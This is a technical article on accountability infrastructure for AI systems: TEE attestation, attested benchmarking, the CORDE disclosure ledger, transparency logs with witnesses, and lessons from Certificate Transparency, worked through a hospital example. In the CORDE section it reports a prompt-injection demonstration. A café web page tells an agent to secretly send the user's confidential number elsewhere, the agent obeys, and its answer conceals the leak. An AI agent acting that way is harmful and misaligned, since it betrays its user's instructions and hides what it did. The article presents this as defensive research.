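Spina and colleagues place the appraiser inside the TEE or right beside it, a design they call a *split verifier*. One component gathers the evidence and the appraiser evaluates it locally, so only a signed result leaves the machine. This avoids exporting gigabytes of memory data at every check. It also keeps details of running programs private, which would suit a hospital that must keep patient data in its own environment.

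The drawback is that outsiders see less. If researchers discover in August that a pattern of memory changes indicates tampering, nobody can look for it in June's evidence unless the hospital kept the raw data. An outside appraiser that had stored this data could re-examine it.

The appraiser's location matters less than who configures it. The draft warns that an appraiser with bad settings could sign passing results for systems that should fail, and recommends measuring those settings as well. It also bars the customer from overriding the platform vendor's reference values for the operating system and monitoring tools. In the hospital's case, the attestation provider could write the appraisal rules, supply the reference values and check from outside that the hospital's machine had loaded both. This would preserve the hospital's privacy and keep the result largely independent. If the hospital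 wrote the rules, the TEE would only guarantee that the machine applied them as written.

A separate component, the publisher, sends out the results and could hide a failure. The draft guards against this with signatures made inside the TEE, a presumption of failure when reports stop, and a public transparency log. The draft calls a mismatch between the publisher's reports and the log irrefutable proof that the publisher lied. Comparing the two works only if results reach the log by a route the publisher cannot block.

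### Running a benchmark inside a TEE

Hardware evidence can also help an assessor test a model. Suppose the company that makes the hospital's AI model won't give an assessor its weights, and the assessor won't reveal the test questions in case the company trains the model on them. Attestable Audits, the protocol that Schnabl and colleagues propose, lets both sides load encrypted files into a TEE that neither controls:

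1. The TEE creates a key pair and signs evidence of its own software and public key.
2. The company and the assessor check that evidence, then each encrypt their files for the TEE.
3. The TEE runs the test in an isolated area, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the measurements.
4. The TEE signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, test code and test data to a single overall score.
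5. It publishes the statement in a transparency log.

When someone later uses the model in another TEE, that TEE fetches the statement from the log and runs the model only if its hash matches. The user gets a signed record linking the model, its score, the prompt and the answer. The lawyer could use this record to confirm that the model that drafted the June note was the one that had been tested.

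Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Memory limits forced them to compress its weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. Their protocol includes the log, but the costs they report cover only the computing.

| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | Graphics processor, no TEE |
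|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Score on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

Running the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE) cost about 2.2 times as much as running it on the same number of ordinary cores. The TEE slowed the model by only about 10%, and most of the extra cost came from renting a larger machine so that some cores could remain outside the TEE.

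The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of using a graphics processor, matches the figures for ordinary cores without a TEE. By the same figures, the TEE version cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a TEE on a graphics processor could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not test one.

Compressing the model creates another difficulty because the compressed and full versions can behave differently. The full model scored 7.5 points higher on general knowledge, a gap Schnabl and colleagues attribute partly to compression. They suggest that a company could deploy the full model after using the protocol to prove that the compressed one came from it, but a hospital running the full model would then have a score only for the compressed one.

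The TEE proves that a test ran as written, but the assessor still has to decide whether general-knowledge questions are a useful test of how the system handles clinical notes.

### CORDE's operator-run ledger

If hardware can show which software an operator runs, perhaps the operator could also run the log, with no outside party. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) at the company Acompany built a system of this kind, described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. They published the design, called CORDE, in November.

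CORDE runs an AI agent in a TEE that hides users' data from the operator. The agent sometimes has to send some of that data out, for example to a search engine. CORDE requires the software to *declare* the data first, by recording its exact contents, the recipient and a stated reason in a ledger that the user can read. The same operator runs this ledger in a separate TEE.

In a demonstration, a user gave the agent a secret reference number, told it not to share the number, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction to send the number to another address without telling the user, and the agent followed it. The agent's answer gave only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could find it because the ledger contained the outgoing request, including the secret number.

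For each disclosure, the agent software first submits a declaration, which the ledger stores under the next number in that user's sequence. The software sends the data only after the ledger confirms the declaration.

This order helps with the problem of missing records. Zhao's proof applies to anyone who has only the log. CORDE's users also have evidence about the program that writes the log, and they can rule out missing declarations if that program has no way to send data without one. To support the claim that it has no such way, Shiina and colleagues wrote a library that labels each user's data and a tool that searches the code for ways around the declaration step. The tool examined 41,622 low-level statements in under eight minutes and found no way around the step.

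**Split views.** The operator could run two genuine ledgers, have the agent write to one and show users the other. Both would pass remote attestation because both run the expected software. CORDE prevents this by tying each copy of the agent service to one ledger:

1. When a ledger starts, it creates a key pair inside its TEE. The public key serves as the ledger's identity.
2. Each copy of the agent service works with only one ledger key, which it cannot change while running.
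3. Before sending any data, the user's software checks the agent service's measurement and asks which ledger key it uses.
4. When the user later requests records, the answer must carry a signature that traces back to the same key. An answer from the second ledger would fail this check.

Another copy of the agent service could reopen a saved conversation while the user was offline. The ledger therefore keeps the key that decrypts conversations and releases it only to copies that have the expected measurement and use the same ledger.

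To detect deleted records, the user sends a nonce with each request. The ledger signs the nonce together with the number of the user's latest record. If that number is 40, the user should receive valid records numbered 1 to 40. An older copy of the ledger's answer would have the wrong nonce.

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on Microsoft's cloud, using an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and three ledger machines. They ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without declarations and 154.34 seconds with them, an increase of 0.44%. Each task involved about 18.5 calls to outside tools, and each declaration took about 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 tool requests matched records in the ledger, and when the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, the agent did not send the data.

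The percentage of added time is small partly because the model was slow. Declarations took about 0.8 seconds of a task that lasted more than two and a half minutes. If a faster model finished in 15 seconds, the same declarations would add about 5%. The researchers also ran each task only once per setup. The agent completed only 13% of tasks both with and without declarations, so CORDE did not cause the failures.

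A shared ledger could store about 880 declarations a second, which the researchers estimate would be enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once.

### What still needs an outsider

CORDE shows that hardware can replace some of the checking that outsiders do. Other transparency logs need witnesses, or readers who compare what they have seen, to catch split views, but each CORDE user can rule out a split view alone. The user still has to start with the right measurements and ledger key, and know that the measured software does what its makers claim.

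A measurement is only a hash, so someone must review the code behind it. Shiina and colleagues assume that users will do this themselves or rely on a trusted third party's audit, but few patients could review an AI service's code. The automatic tool doesn't replace this review, because it treats some components as trusted, including the program that runs the model. A reviewer would also have to watch for an operator that declares data in an encoding only it can read, because the ledger would record the disclosure but the user might not understand it.

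In CORDE, the operator publishes the **reference values** and the ledger key. The paper leaves it to others to work out how to make that publication trustworthy, but it suggests using a separate transparency log, as Apple does for its Private Cloud Compute service.

This gap is more serious for the lawyer than for CORDE's intended users, who check the ledger key before sending any data. The lawyer arrives months later and has to ask the hospital which key it used in June. The hospital could start another genuine ledger, run some harmless drafts through it and hand over that ledger's key. CORDE assumes that the operator cannot impersonate users, but a hospital normally manages its own doctors' accounts. If an attestation provider had logged the correct key in June, the lawyer would notice the switch.

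The chip maker has to be trustworthy in every version of this scheme. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* concludes that hardware "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Studies cited by Schnabl and colleagues show that researchers have compromised attestation hardware. An outside appraiser can respond by refusing evidence from affected versions, while an operator with thousands of affected machines would have reason to delay that decision. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which result to believe, but a single broken TEE could then leak the model or the test questions.

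**An outside copy** of the ledger is still necessary because a TEE cannot stop the operator from switching it off. If too many of CORDE's ledger machines fail at once, the ledger's key is lost. A replacement ledger has a new key, which cannot authenticate the old records. Shiina and colleagues assume that operators will avoid causing visible errors because errors reduce users' trust, although they accept that users may be unable to tell sabotage from an ordinary crash. A hospital facing a lawsuit might well prefer an unexplained crash to a record that the filter was off. Shiina and colleagues mention separate copies for each user as a possible extension, and an attestation provider could hold these where the hospital cannot delete them.

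## How a transparency log exposes tampering

If the attestation provider holds the only outside copy of the hospital's records, it could alter that copy as easily as the hospital could alter its own. A transparency log lets readers detect such changes without keeping a full copy. The log summarises all its entries in one short hash, which readers can save and compare with later hashes.

A hash chain ends in a single hash, but to check one record against it, a reader has to process every later record. In a chain of a million records, the reader might have to download nearly all of them to check one from the first day. Transparency logs avoid this by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree.

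### A tree over eight entries

The usual design comes from Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), define two formulas:

```
leaf hash = HASH(0x00 ‖ entry)
node hash = HASH(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)
```

The symbol ‖ means joining strings end to end. HASH is the log's chosen hash function, typically SHA-256, which outputs 32 bytes. The first byte differs between entries and pairs of joined hashes so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

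Suppose the log has eight entries, e0 to e7, each a countersigned record from one of several hospitals. The lawyer cares about e3. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this with the new hashes until one is left, the *root*.

```
                   root
              /             \
       H0123                   H4567
      /     \                 /     \
  H01         H23         H45         H67
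  /  \        /  \        /  \        /  \
H0    H1    H2    H3    H4    H5    H6    H7
|     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
e0    e1    e2    e3    e4    e5    e6    e7
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log gives the lawyer an *inclusion proof* made up of three hashes, H2, H01 and H4567. The lawyer already has the entry and computes the other hashes needed.

| Step | The lawyer computes | Hash supplied by the log |
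|---|---|---|
| 1 | H3 = HASH(0x00 ‖ e3) | None |
| 2 | H23 = HASH(0x01 ‖ H2 ‖ H3) | H2 |
| 3 | H0123 = HASH(0x01 ‖ H01 ‖ H23) | H01 |
| 4 | root = HASH(0x01 ‖ H0123 ‖ H4567) | H4567 |

If the result matches the log's signed root, entry 3 is in the tree. Changing a single character of the entry would change H3 and every hash above it. The lawyer sees only hashes of the other hospitals' entries.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

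### Proving that nothing earlier has changed

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the lawyer saved the root, H0123, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries and supplies one hash, H4567. The lawyer computes HASH(0x01 ‖ H0123 ‖ H4567) and compares the result with the new root.

If the log's operator had changed entry 1 in the meantime, the new root would depend on a different left half. The operator would then need to find a replacement for H4567 that, combined with the old H0123, gave the new root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

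One hash is enough here because the first four entries fill a complete branch of the tree. A lawyer who had saved the root at three entries would need four hashes, H2, H3, H01 and H4567. H2 and H01 rebuild the old root, and all four together rebuild the new one. Laurie and colleagues show that the number of hashes never exceeds the height of the tree plus one, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs at most 21.

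### Checkpoints

A root is useful as evidence only if the log has signed it. The log therefore publishes checkpoints, which contain the log's name, the number of entries, the root and a signature. The example in *tlog cosignature* uses three short lines to give the name, size and root of a log with 20,852,163 entries. An inclusion proof for any entry in that log would need at most 25 hashes.

According to the *tlog checkpoint* specification, a log must never sign a checkpoint that is inconsistent with one it signed before. A log can still break this rule, but anyone who obtains two inconsistent checkpoints with valid signatures can prove that it did.

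### Two valid histories

Suppose the hospital's software records "filter off" for the lawyer's draft. The hospital persuades the provider to countersign a second version that reads "filter ran", and the log's operator agrees to help. The insurer already has a copy of the true record and will look for it in the log, so the operator keeps two trees from then on. The tree it shows the insurer has "filter off" as entry 3, and the tree it shows the lawyer has "filter ran" as entry 3.

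Each tree has its own root, and the log signs both. When the log reaches eight entries, the insurer and the lawyer each receive a valid inclusion proof for entry 3. As the log grows, each also receives valid consistency proofs, because each tree extends its own earlier versions, so neither can find anything wrong by checking more carefully.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can evade their auditing methods in this way, and that readers therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave a solution to other work.

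The simplest remedy is for readers to compare checkpoints. If the insurer and the lawyer each have a checkpoint for eight entries but the roots differ, anyone with the log's public key can verify that both were signed with the log's key. The operator could only claim that someone had stolen the key. If one checkpoint covers eight entries and the other twelve, the readers can request a consistency proof between them. The operator cannot supply one if the checkpoints come from conflicting versions of the log, but can blame an outage, so two conflicting checkpoints of the same size are stronger evidence.

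Readers can compare checkpoints only if they know about each other. The lawyer may not know that the insurer has a checkpoint, and a log operator who expects this can cheat with little risk of being caught. Software could exchange checkpoints automatically, a practice called *gossip*. However, *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a set of design notes from the open-source logging project Sigsum, argues against requiring proof-checking software to do this because it would add too much complexity.

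The same notes treat a "slow-down" attack as part of the same problem. In this attack, the log has only one history but shows a reader an old version of it. The lawyer might receive the four-entry checkpoint long after the log has added a notice withdrawing entry 3. Every proof would pass, and comparing checkpoints would show no contradiction, because the eight-entry version extends the four-entry one. The lawyer therefore needs evidence of how recent the checkpoint is.

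### How witnesses expose a split

A witness compares checkpoints so that readers don't have to find each other to do so. Under the *tlog witness* specification, the log sends the witness each new checkpoint, along with a consistency proof from the last one the witness recorded. The witness checks the proof and returns a *cosignature*, which is a timestamped signature. The log adds the cosignature to the checkpoint, and a reader can then check everything offline.

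The timestamp on each cosignature also helps against slow-down attacks, in which a reader is shown an old checkpoint. The reader can reject a checkpoint whose newest cosignature is a week old, and an honest witness that has seen eight entries will not sign the four-entry version again.

A witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint from each log, so running one takes few resources. It does not read the entries, so it would sign a checkpoint even if every entry falsely stated that the filter ran.

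A single honest witness can verify that a log has only added to the history that the witness saw. It can't detect a split view on its own, because the log's operator can show other witnesses a different history.

Suppose the log has five witnesses: a university, a patients' charity, a security company, a foreign regulator and the hospital's IT contractor. The insurer and the lawyer each accept a checkpoint only if at least three witnesses have signed it. The log sends one history to the university and the charity, and the other to the security company and the regulator. These four are honest, and each signs the only history it has seen. The contractor, the only dishonest witness, signs both, which gives each history the three signatures it needs.

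Under a three-of-five rule, a log needs three dishonest witnesses to rewrite something that all five have already signed, because the honest witnesses would refuse the new version. If the two histories differ only in new entries, the log can create the split with one dishonest witness. With n witnesses and a threshold of k, the two histories need 2k signatures between them. An honest witness signs at most one of them, so at least 2k − n witnesses have to sign both.

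| Signatures required | Colluding witnesses needed for a new split | Colluding witnesses needed to rewrite what all have signed | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A threshold of half the witnesses or fewer gives no protection against a new split. A very high threshold lets a single outage stop the log from producing checkpoints that readers accept. Four of five looks like a sensible compromise for the hospital's log, since clinical notes can wait for a cosignature. The calculation also assumes that both readers use the same witness list and threshold.

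Witnesses need to be independent of the log's operator because the operator already wants the deception to succeed. An operator that also ran one of the five witnesses could split a three-of-five log without outside help. Witnesses need to be independent of the hospital for the same reason, as the contractor's role in the example shows. Even if the log required four of five signatures, an operator with one witness of its own would need only two more, and the hospital might control both. A count of independent witnesses should therefore be based on the organisations that run them and who owns those organisations, rather than on the number of keys.

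A dishonest witness that signs two conflicting checkpoints risks being caught. Each checkpoint carries its signature as well as the log's, so anyone who later finds both can prove that the witness signed two different histories.

In Certificate Transparency, readers instead rely on several logs. Mozilla requires signed timestamps from two separate log operators for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and three timestamps for a longer one (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). A provider could submit each record to two logs. The hospital would then have to corrupt both logs to hide a record, but either log could still show different readers different histories.

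### SCITT

A Merkle tree can hold any data, so each log needs rules about what it will accept. *SCITT* (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) provides a common framework for these rules. Birkholz and colleagues published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. It is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's Standards Track, whereas RFC 9162 is only Experimental. They wrote SCITT for software supply chains, but its formats can carry other kinds of statements.

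In SCITT's terms, the attestation provider is the *issuer*. Its countersigned record would be a *signed statement*, provided it used SCITT's format. The log is a *transparency service*, and it handles a submission in five steps:

1. It authenticates whoever is submitting the statement.
2. It verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the required fields are present.
3. It applies its *registration policy*, the published conditions for entry.
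4. It adds the statement to its log.
5. It returns a log receipt, which must include the means to prove inclusion.

The service can also check the contents against rules for a particular kind of statement. For example, a log for clinical AI could reject records with no policy hash. If the contents are too sensitive to send, the issuer can sign a hash of them instead.

The policy has to be an entry in the log, and the service must apply the latest version. An auditor can then repeat each check under the rules in force at the time. This is useful because the log's operator is free to change the policy. If, in May, a log started accepting records without evidence from the filter's server, anyone who read the log could see the change.

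Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation. They write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", and that issuers can make false statements deliberately or by mistake. The comparison works best with notaries in countries such as the United States, who check a signer's identity and record the signing but usually don't check whether the document is true.

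Even with registration, an issuer can submit some of its statements and withhold the rest, which leaves the same gap as an unrecorded draft does earlier in the process. The order of entries may also differ from the order in which the issuer signed them. To partly protect against withholding, readers should refuse any statement for which they can't find a log receipt from a service they trust. A hospital that followed this rule would not rely on a countersigned record that the provider had kept out of the log.

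SCITT forbids split views but lets each service decide how to prevent them, and it does not require witnesses. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, while consistency proofs are optional. A lawyer who knows only that a log follows SCITT therefore still has to ask who checks that everyone sees the same history.

One of its recovery procedures is also hard to combine with witnesses. If a thief steals the key that signs receipts, the service may roll the log back to before the theft and issue new receipts. A witness that had signed a later checkpoint would refuse to sign the shortened log, because it couldn't tell a recovery from a cover-up. The service would probably have to freeze the old log and open a new one under another name, so readers could inspect both.

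*Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) proposes a web interface between software and a log, which SCITT itself does not define. It was still a working-group draft in May 2026. A log that can issue a receipt quickly returns it at once. A slower log returns an address where the client can check for the receipt later, and a log that refuses a statement returns an error. The draft also recommends keeping retired public keys available for as long as anyone might need to verify an old receipt, which could be decades for a hospital.

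### Who sets the clock

A lawyer who needs to know when a provider logged a record normally has to rely on dates assigned by the log itself. RFC 9162 doesn't require entries to be in date order, so a log could add a record in August and date it June.

Witnessed checkpoints limit how far a log's operator can falsify an entry's date. Suppose witnesses signed a checkpoint with 5,000 entries at 10:00 and another with 5,060 entries at 10:10. Entry 5,030 was not in the first, so the operator must have added it in those ten minutes, whatever date it carries. The operator can still misstate the time within that interval, so more frequent checkpoints reduce the possible error.

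A log can also delay adding a record. In Certificate Transparency, a log responds to a submission with a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, the *maximum merge delay*. RFC 9162 sets no upper limit on that period. With a 24-hour period, a log could leave a record out of the tree for most of a day, or backdate its promise by up to a day, without breaking the rule. SCITT is stricter and requires the log to register a statement before it releases the receipt. A SCITT log could still delay a submission, but the hospital would notice that it had no receipt.

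Fassbender (2026), in *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services*, objects that in SCITT the organisation that manages the evidence also manages its timeline. His document is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit and the IETF has not endorsed. His company, Umarise, runs a service of the kind he proposes, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. The objection is sound for a log without witnesses.

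The established solution is an outside **timestamp authority**. The log sends it a hash, which the authority signs together with the current time. The proof arrives quickly, but the lawyer has to trust the authority's clock and key. Fassbender explains that old timestamps stay valid if the authority closes in an orderly way, but not if it revokes its certificate because someone stole the key.

**Public anchoring** places the hash in a record that no single organisation controls. Under Fassbender's proposal, a server combines many hashes into a Merkle tree and puts the root in a Bitcoin transaction. The lawyer can later show that the hash existed before a particular Bitcoin block. Anchoring usually takes hours, and the draft recommends waiting for at least six blocks, counting the one that contains the root. Block producers can set timestamps within limits, so the proof strictly establishes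 a position in the chain, not an exact time.

Fassbender acknowledges that his two services do not yet wait for six blocks before marking a proof as anchored. He also acknowledges that his published checking tool gets its Bitcoin data from a single website, which under his own rules makes a result "unverifiable" instead of valid.

| Source of time | Typical delay | What the lawyer must trust |
|---|---|---|
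| The log's clock | None | The log |
| Witness cosignatures | Until the next checkpoint | Enough of the witnesses |
| Timestamp authority | Seconds | The authority's clock and key |
| Bitcoin anchoring | Hours | The Bitcoin network and the tool that reads it |

A single anchored timestamp covers a checkpoint and every entry beneath it, so the overhead per record is tiny. But anchoring alone does not prevent a split view, because a log with two trees could anchor both roots. Someone would still have to find and compare them. For the hospital, witness cosignatures every few minutes plus a daily timestamp from an outside authority would probably be enough.

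### Who should run the log

The hospital, the attestation provider or a third organisation could run the log. The table compares what each could do.

| Who runs the log | Without witnesses | With enough independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Drop entries or show different histories | Refuse an entry, delay it or shut the log down |
| Attestation provider | Do the same, and countersign replacement records | Countersign a record but never log it, or shut the log down |
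| Third organisation | Drop entries or show different histories, but not forge countersignatures | Refuse an entry, delay it or shut the log down, with less to gain |

The hospital could run an honest log if outsiders witnessed it. Geomys, a company that maintains open-source security software, has written about adding a transparency log to a keyserver, a service that hands out people's public keys, so that users can hold its operator to account. The hospital's log would carry the provider's countersignatures, and the witnesses would notice any rewriting. But the hospital could switch the log off after an accident, much as it could crash the hardware-protected ledger in CORDE.

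The provider is the convenient choice to run the log because it already receives every record. However, it would then hold both the signing key and the database, which is what made the hospital's own log unconvincing. Suppose the provider countersigned a record in June that its own rules should have rejected. In August it could replace the record, countersign the new version, rebuild the tree and sign a new root. A reader who arrived afterwards would see every check pass. The provider therefore needs outside witnesses, just as the hospital needs the provider, because nobody should have to trust a log that its owner can rewrite.

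Certificate authorities, which issue website certificates, offer a partial precedent. Let's Encrypt submits all its certificates to public logs and also runs its own logs, according to its page *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. Mozilla requires separate log operators, so Let's Encrypt's own logs are not enough to satisfy the browser.

A third organisation running the log has neither the hospital's key nor the provider's, so it can't invent a countersigned record. It also has less reason to hide the provider's mistakes, unless the provider is its main customer. This arrangement costs more, and every record then depends on one more service staying online. The organisation can still show different histories to different people, so it needs witnesses too.

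If a provider could adopt only one safeguard, independent witnesses for its own log would probably be worth more than an unwitnessed log run by someone else. The provider would then need help to cheat, whereas the operator of an unwitnessed log can do it alone. The main remaining weakness would be that the provider could withhold entries, which the hospital can catch by checking its log receipts.

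### Witnesses and log software in 2026

The software for running logs is fairly mature. Sunlight, by Filippo Valsorda, and TesseraCT, from Google's TrustFabric team, both run production certificate logs. Let's Encrypt now uses Sunlight for its logs.

A bug can still put a log out of use. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a section of a production log that the company retired because of a bug in TesseraCT. If a bug put wrong data into a log's Merkle tree, the operator couldn't quietly repair it, because the correction would change the root and look like tampering. An attestation provider should therefore decide in advance how it would close a damaged log and move its customers to a new one.

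Witnesses are further behind. The table shows several public services and how far each had got.

| Witness operator | State | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TrustFabric team | Development and staging, as of April 2026 | Production witness in preparation |
| IPng Networks | Testing and staging, as of November 2026 | No launch date for production |
| Geomys | Staging | Runs development software |
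| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis | In a production policy since 2025 | Serve the Sigsum project |

A staging service is used for testing before the real one. Google runs its staging witness on a best-effort basis, so no engineer gets an alert at night if it fails, and invites anyone who needs a guaranteed level of service to get in touch. IPng Networks also offers only best effort, but it has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs at 600 requests a second and plans to support it until December 2029. Capacity therefore seems to be sufficient, but users lack a choice of separate organisations that promise to stay online.

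Witnesses also have limited independence from log operators. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* describes the project's first built-in policy for production use, which has two logs and three witnesses. Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN each run one log and one witness. If a reader required signatures from two of the three witnesses, either company could show different readers different versions of its log with only its own witness colluding. A reader could prevent this by ignoring the log operator's witness and requiring signatures from both of the others, but an outage at either one would then block every new checkpoint.

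Shared hosting can also tie a witness to a log. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* discloses that this witness runs in the same process as the company's staging logs and on the same machine as its production logs. That is reasonable for testing, but an intruder who took over the machine could control both the witness and the logs.

There can also be fewer independent witnesses than devices. The ArmoredWitness project has placed 15 small witness devices with trusted people, but *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, a website for developers of transparency logs, describes Google's TrustFabric team as the single "reputational unit" behind them. A cautious reader would count all 15 as one witness in the threshold calculation.

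Several of these services download shared lists from witness-network.org to decide which logs to watch, and Sigsum has added support for such lists to its tools. The operator of a new log can apply once instead of approaching each witness separately, but whoever maintains the lists gains some influence over which logs have witnesses.

*tlog checkpoint* now recommends that logs sign with ML-DSA-44, a signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and IPng Networks publishes ML-DSA-44 keys for both its witnesses. The newer *Transparency Log Cosignatures* lets a cosigner attach statements to a checkpoint beyond the claim that the log is consistent. Readers of a checkpoint will then need to know which statements each cosigner makes.

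An attestation provider that opened a log in late 2026 could therefore get the software free but would struggle to find four or five independent production witnesses. It could ask organisations with a stake in honest records, such as patients' groups, universities and health regulators, to run witnesses. If it paid them, the questions about who chooses and pays the provider would also apply to its witnesses.

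## Who reads the logs, and what they have found

Witnesses never read the entries, so a log with five reliable witnesses can still fill up with false records. Catching them requires a monitor who can recognize a false record and impose consequences on whoever is responsible. Certificate Transparency provides more than ten years of evidence on how well such monitoring works.

### The DigiNotar breach

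When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the bank's domain name. Browsers trust dozens of authorities, and nearly any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. An intruder who takes over one authority can therefore impersonate almost any website.

In July 2011 an intruder issued fraudulent certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted 531 of them, including one that covered Google's subdomains. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, but did not tell the public. Browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, encountered the false Google certificate. The fraud came to light in late August only because Chrome had a built-in list of Google's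 real keys. Chrome warned an Iranian Gmail user, who asked about the warning on a help forum. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

DigiNotar kept its log files on the servers that the intruder had broken into, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. The absence of suspicious entries therefore didn't prove that nothing had happened, and nobody could be sure that the list of 531 fraudulent certificates was complete.

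Researchers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency and published its first specification in 2013. Public logs let domain owners find false certificates for their domains without waiting for a chance warning, but they don't stop a corrupted authority from issuing them.

### Compulsory logging and the fall of Symantec

Certificate authorities had little reason to publish their own mistakes, so browser makers forced them to. Chrome started requiring proof of logging in 2015 for "extended validation" certificates, which involve extra identity checks, and then for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed later in 2018 and Firefox in 2025. A visitor to a site with an unlogged certificate now sees a warning instead of the page, so a certificate has to be logged to be useful to a website.

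In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it. It was an extended validation certificate, so Chrome's first rule already applied to it. Symantec said its staff had made the certificate during testing, and reported 23 test certificates in all. Google's engineers found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec searched again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains.

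Google then made Symantec log every new certificate from June 2016, two years before the rule applied to all issuers. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate-monitoring business, used the logs to find Symantec certificates for example.com that the domain's owner had not requested. Google traced the problem to partner companies that issued certificates on Symantec's behalf, and put the number of doubtful certificates at 30,000 or more. Symantec disputed that figure and admitted to 127. Symantec sold its certificate business to its rival DigiCert for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert, and by October 2018 Chrome had stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old systems.

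The logs supplied the first examples in both episodes, but the larger numbers came from Symantec's answers to Google. Symantec had to answer because Google made the most popular browser. Google also owned the domain in the first case, ran some of the logs, and employed people to read them. Few other fields have a single company in all of those roles, and some of the results came from Google's market share rather than from the logs' Merkle trees.

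### Monitors in practice

Most domain owners rely on a monitoring service to read the logs for them. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) checked five such services against the data in 88 logs, using certificates for 6,000 websites. None could guarantee a complete list of a site's certificates, and for some sites even the combined results of all five probably had gaps. Running a private monitor was impractical for an ordinary owner, because the smallest set of logs worth watching grew by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day.

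Organizations able to monitor the logs can also miss certificates that should not have been issued. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs logs itself and offers certificate alerts to its customers, yet it learned of the certificates only in September 2025, from a discussion on a public mailing list. It admitted that its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, and that it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains because they produced too much noise.

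False alarms are a large part of the noise in log monitoring. In 2016 Facebook's monitor found certificates for some of its addresses that its security team had not approved, but a hosting company had requested them with another Facebook team's permission. An attestation log would probably produce many such alarms, since a hospital's test system and its real one can easily send records under the same name.

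### Applying the four conditions to hospital notes

Certificate Transparency worked against Symantec because the log entries were public, some readers had a strong interest in them and could recognise an error, and one of those readers could punish it.

Publishing certificates reveals little private information, because a server already shows its certificate to every visitor. A clinical note is confidential, so the hospital's log can hold only hashes and some details about the event. Patients have the strongest interest in those entries, but they don't know which entry belongs to which visit. The insurer and the health regulator may also read the log, although neither has a reason to care about one note until something goes wrong.

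The hardest condition to meet is that a reader must be able to recognise a bad entry. A certificate contains a readable name, so the owner of that name can spot a certificate it didn't order, but a reader can't recognise anything in the hash of a note. Which readers could notice a problem depends on the kind of problem.

| Problem | Who could notice it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| A countersignature that the provider never made | The provider | Its own list of signatures |
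| A record that the hospital never sent | The hospital | Its own decision records |
| A hash that doesn't match the note | The patient or the lawyer | The exact draft, the entry's position in the log, and the key if the hash is keyed |
| A note with no entry | The patient or the AI supplier | Knowledge that AI drafted the note, or a separate count of drafts |
| A false statement that the filter ran | Nobody who reads only the log | Evidence from the filter's server |

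The provider and the hospital are in much the same position as a domain owner, because they know what they signed or sent. But the errors they can catch this way mainly hurt them. The errors that hurt the patient are in the last three rows, where the comparison with certificates is weak.

The hospital could give each patient the log receipt with the note, so that an app could check the entry automatically. Suppose the hospital leaves one note in 100 out of the log, and 200 randomly chosen patients check theirs. The chance that at least one of them finds a missing entry is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if the hospital leaves out only the note with the wrong dose, it gets caught only if that patient checks. The patient would also have to know that an AI system drafted the note.

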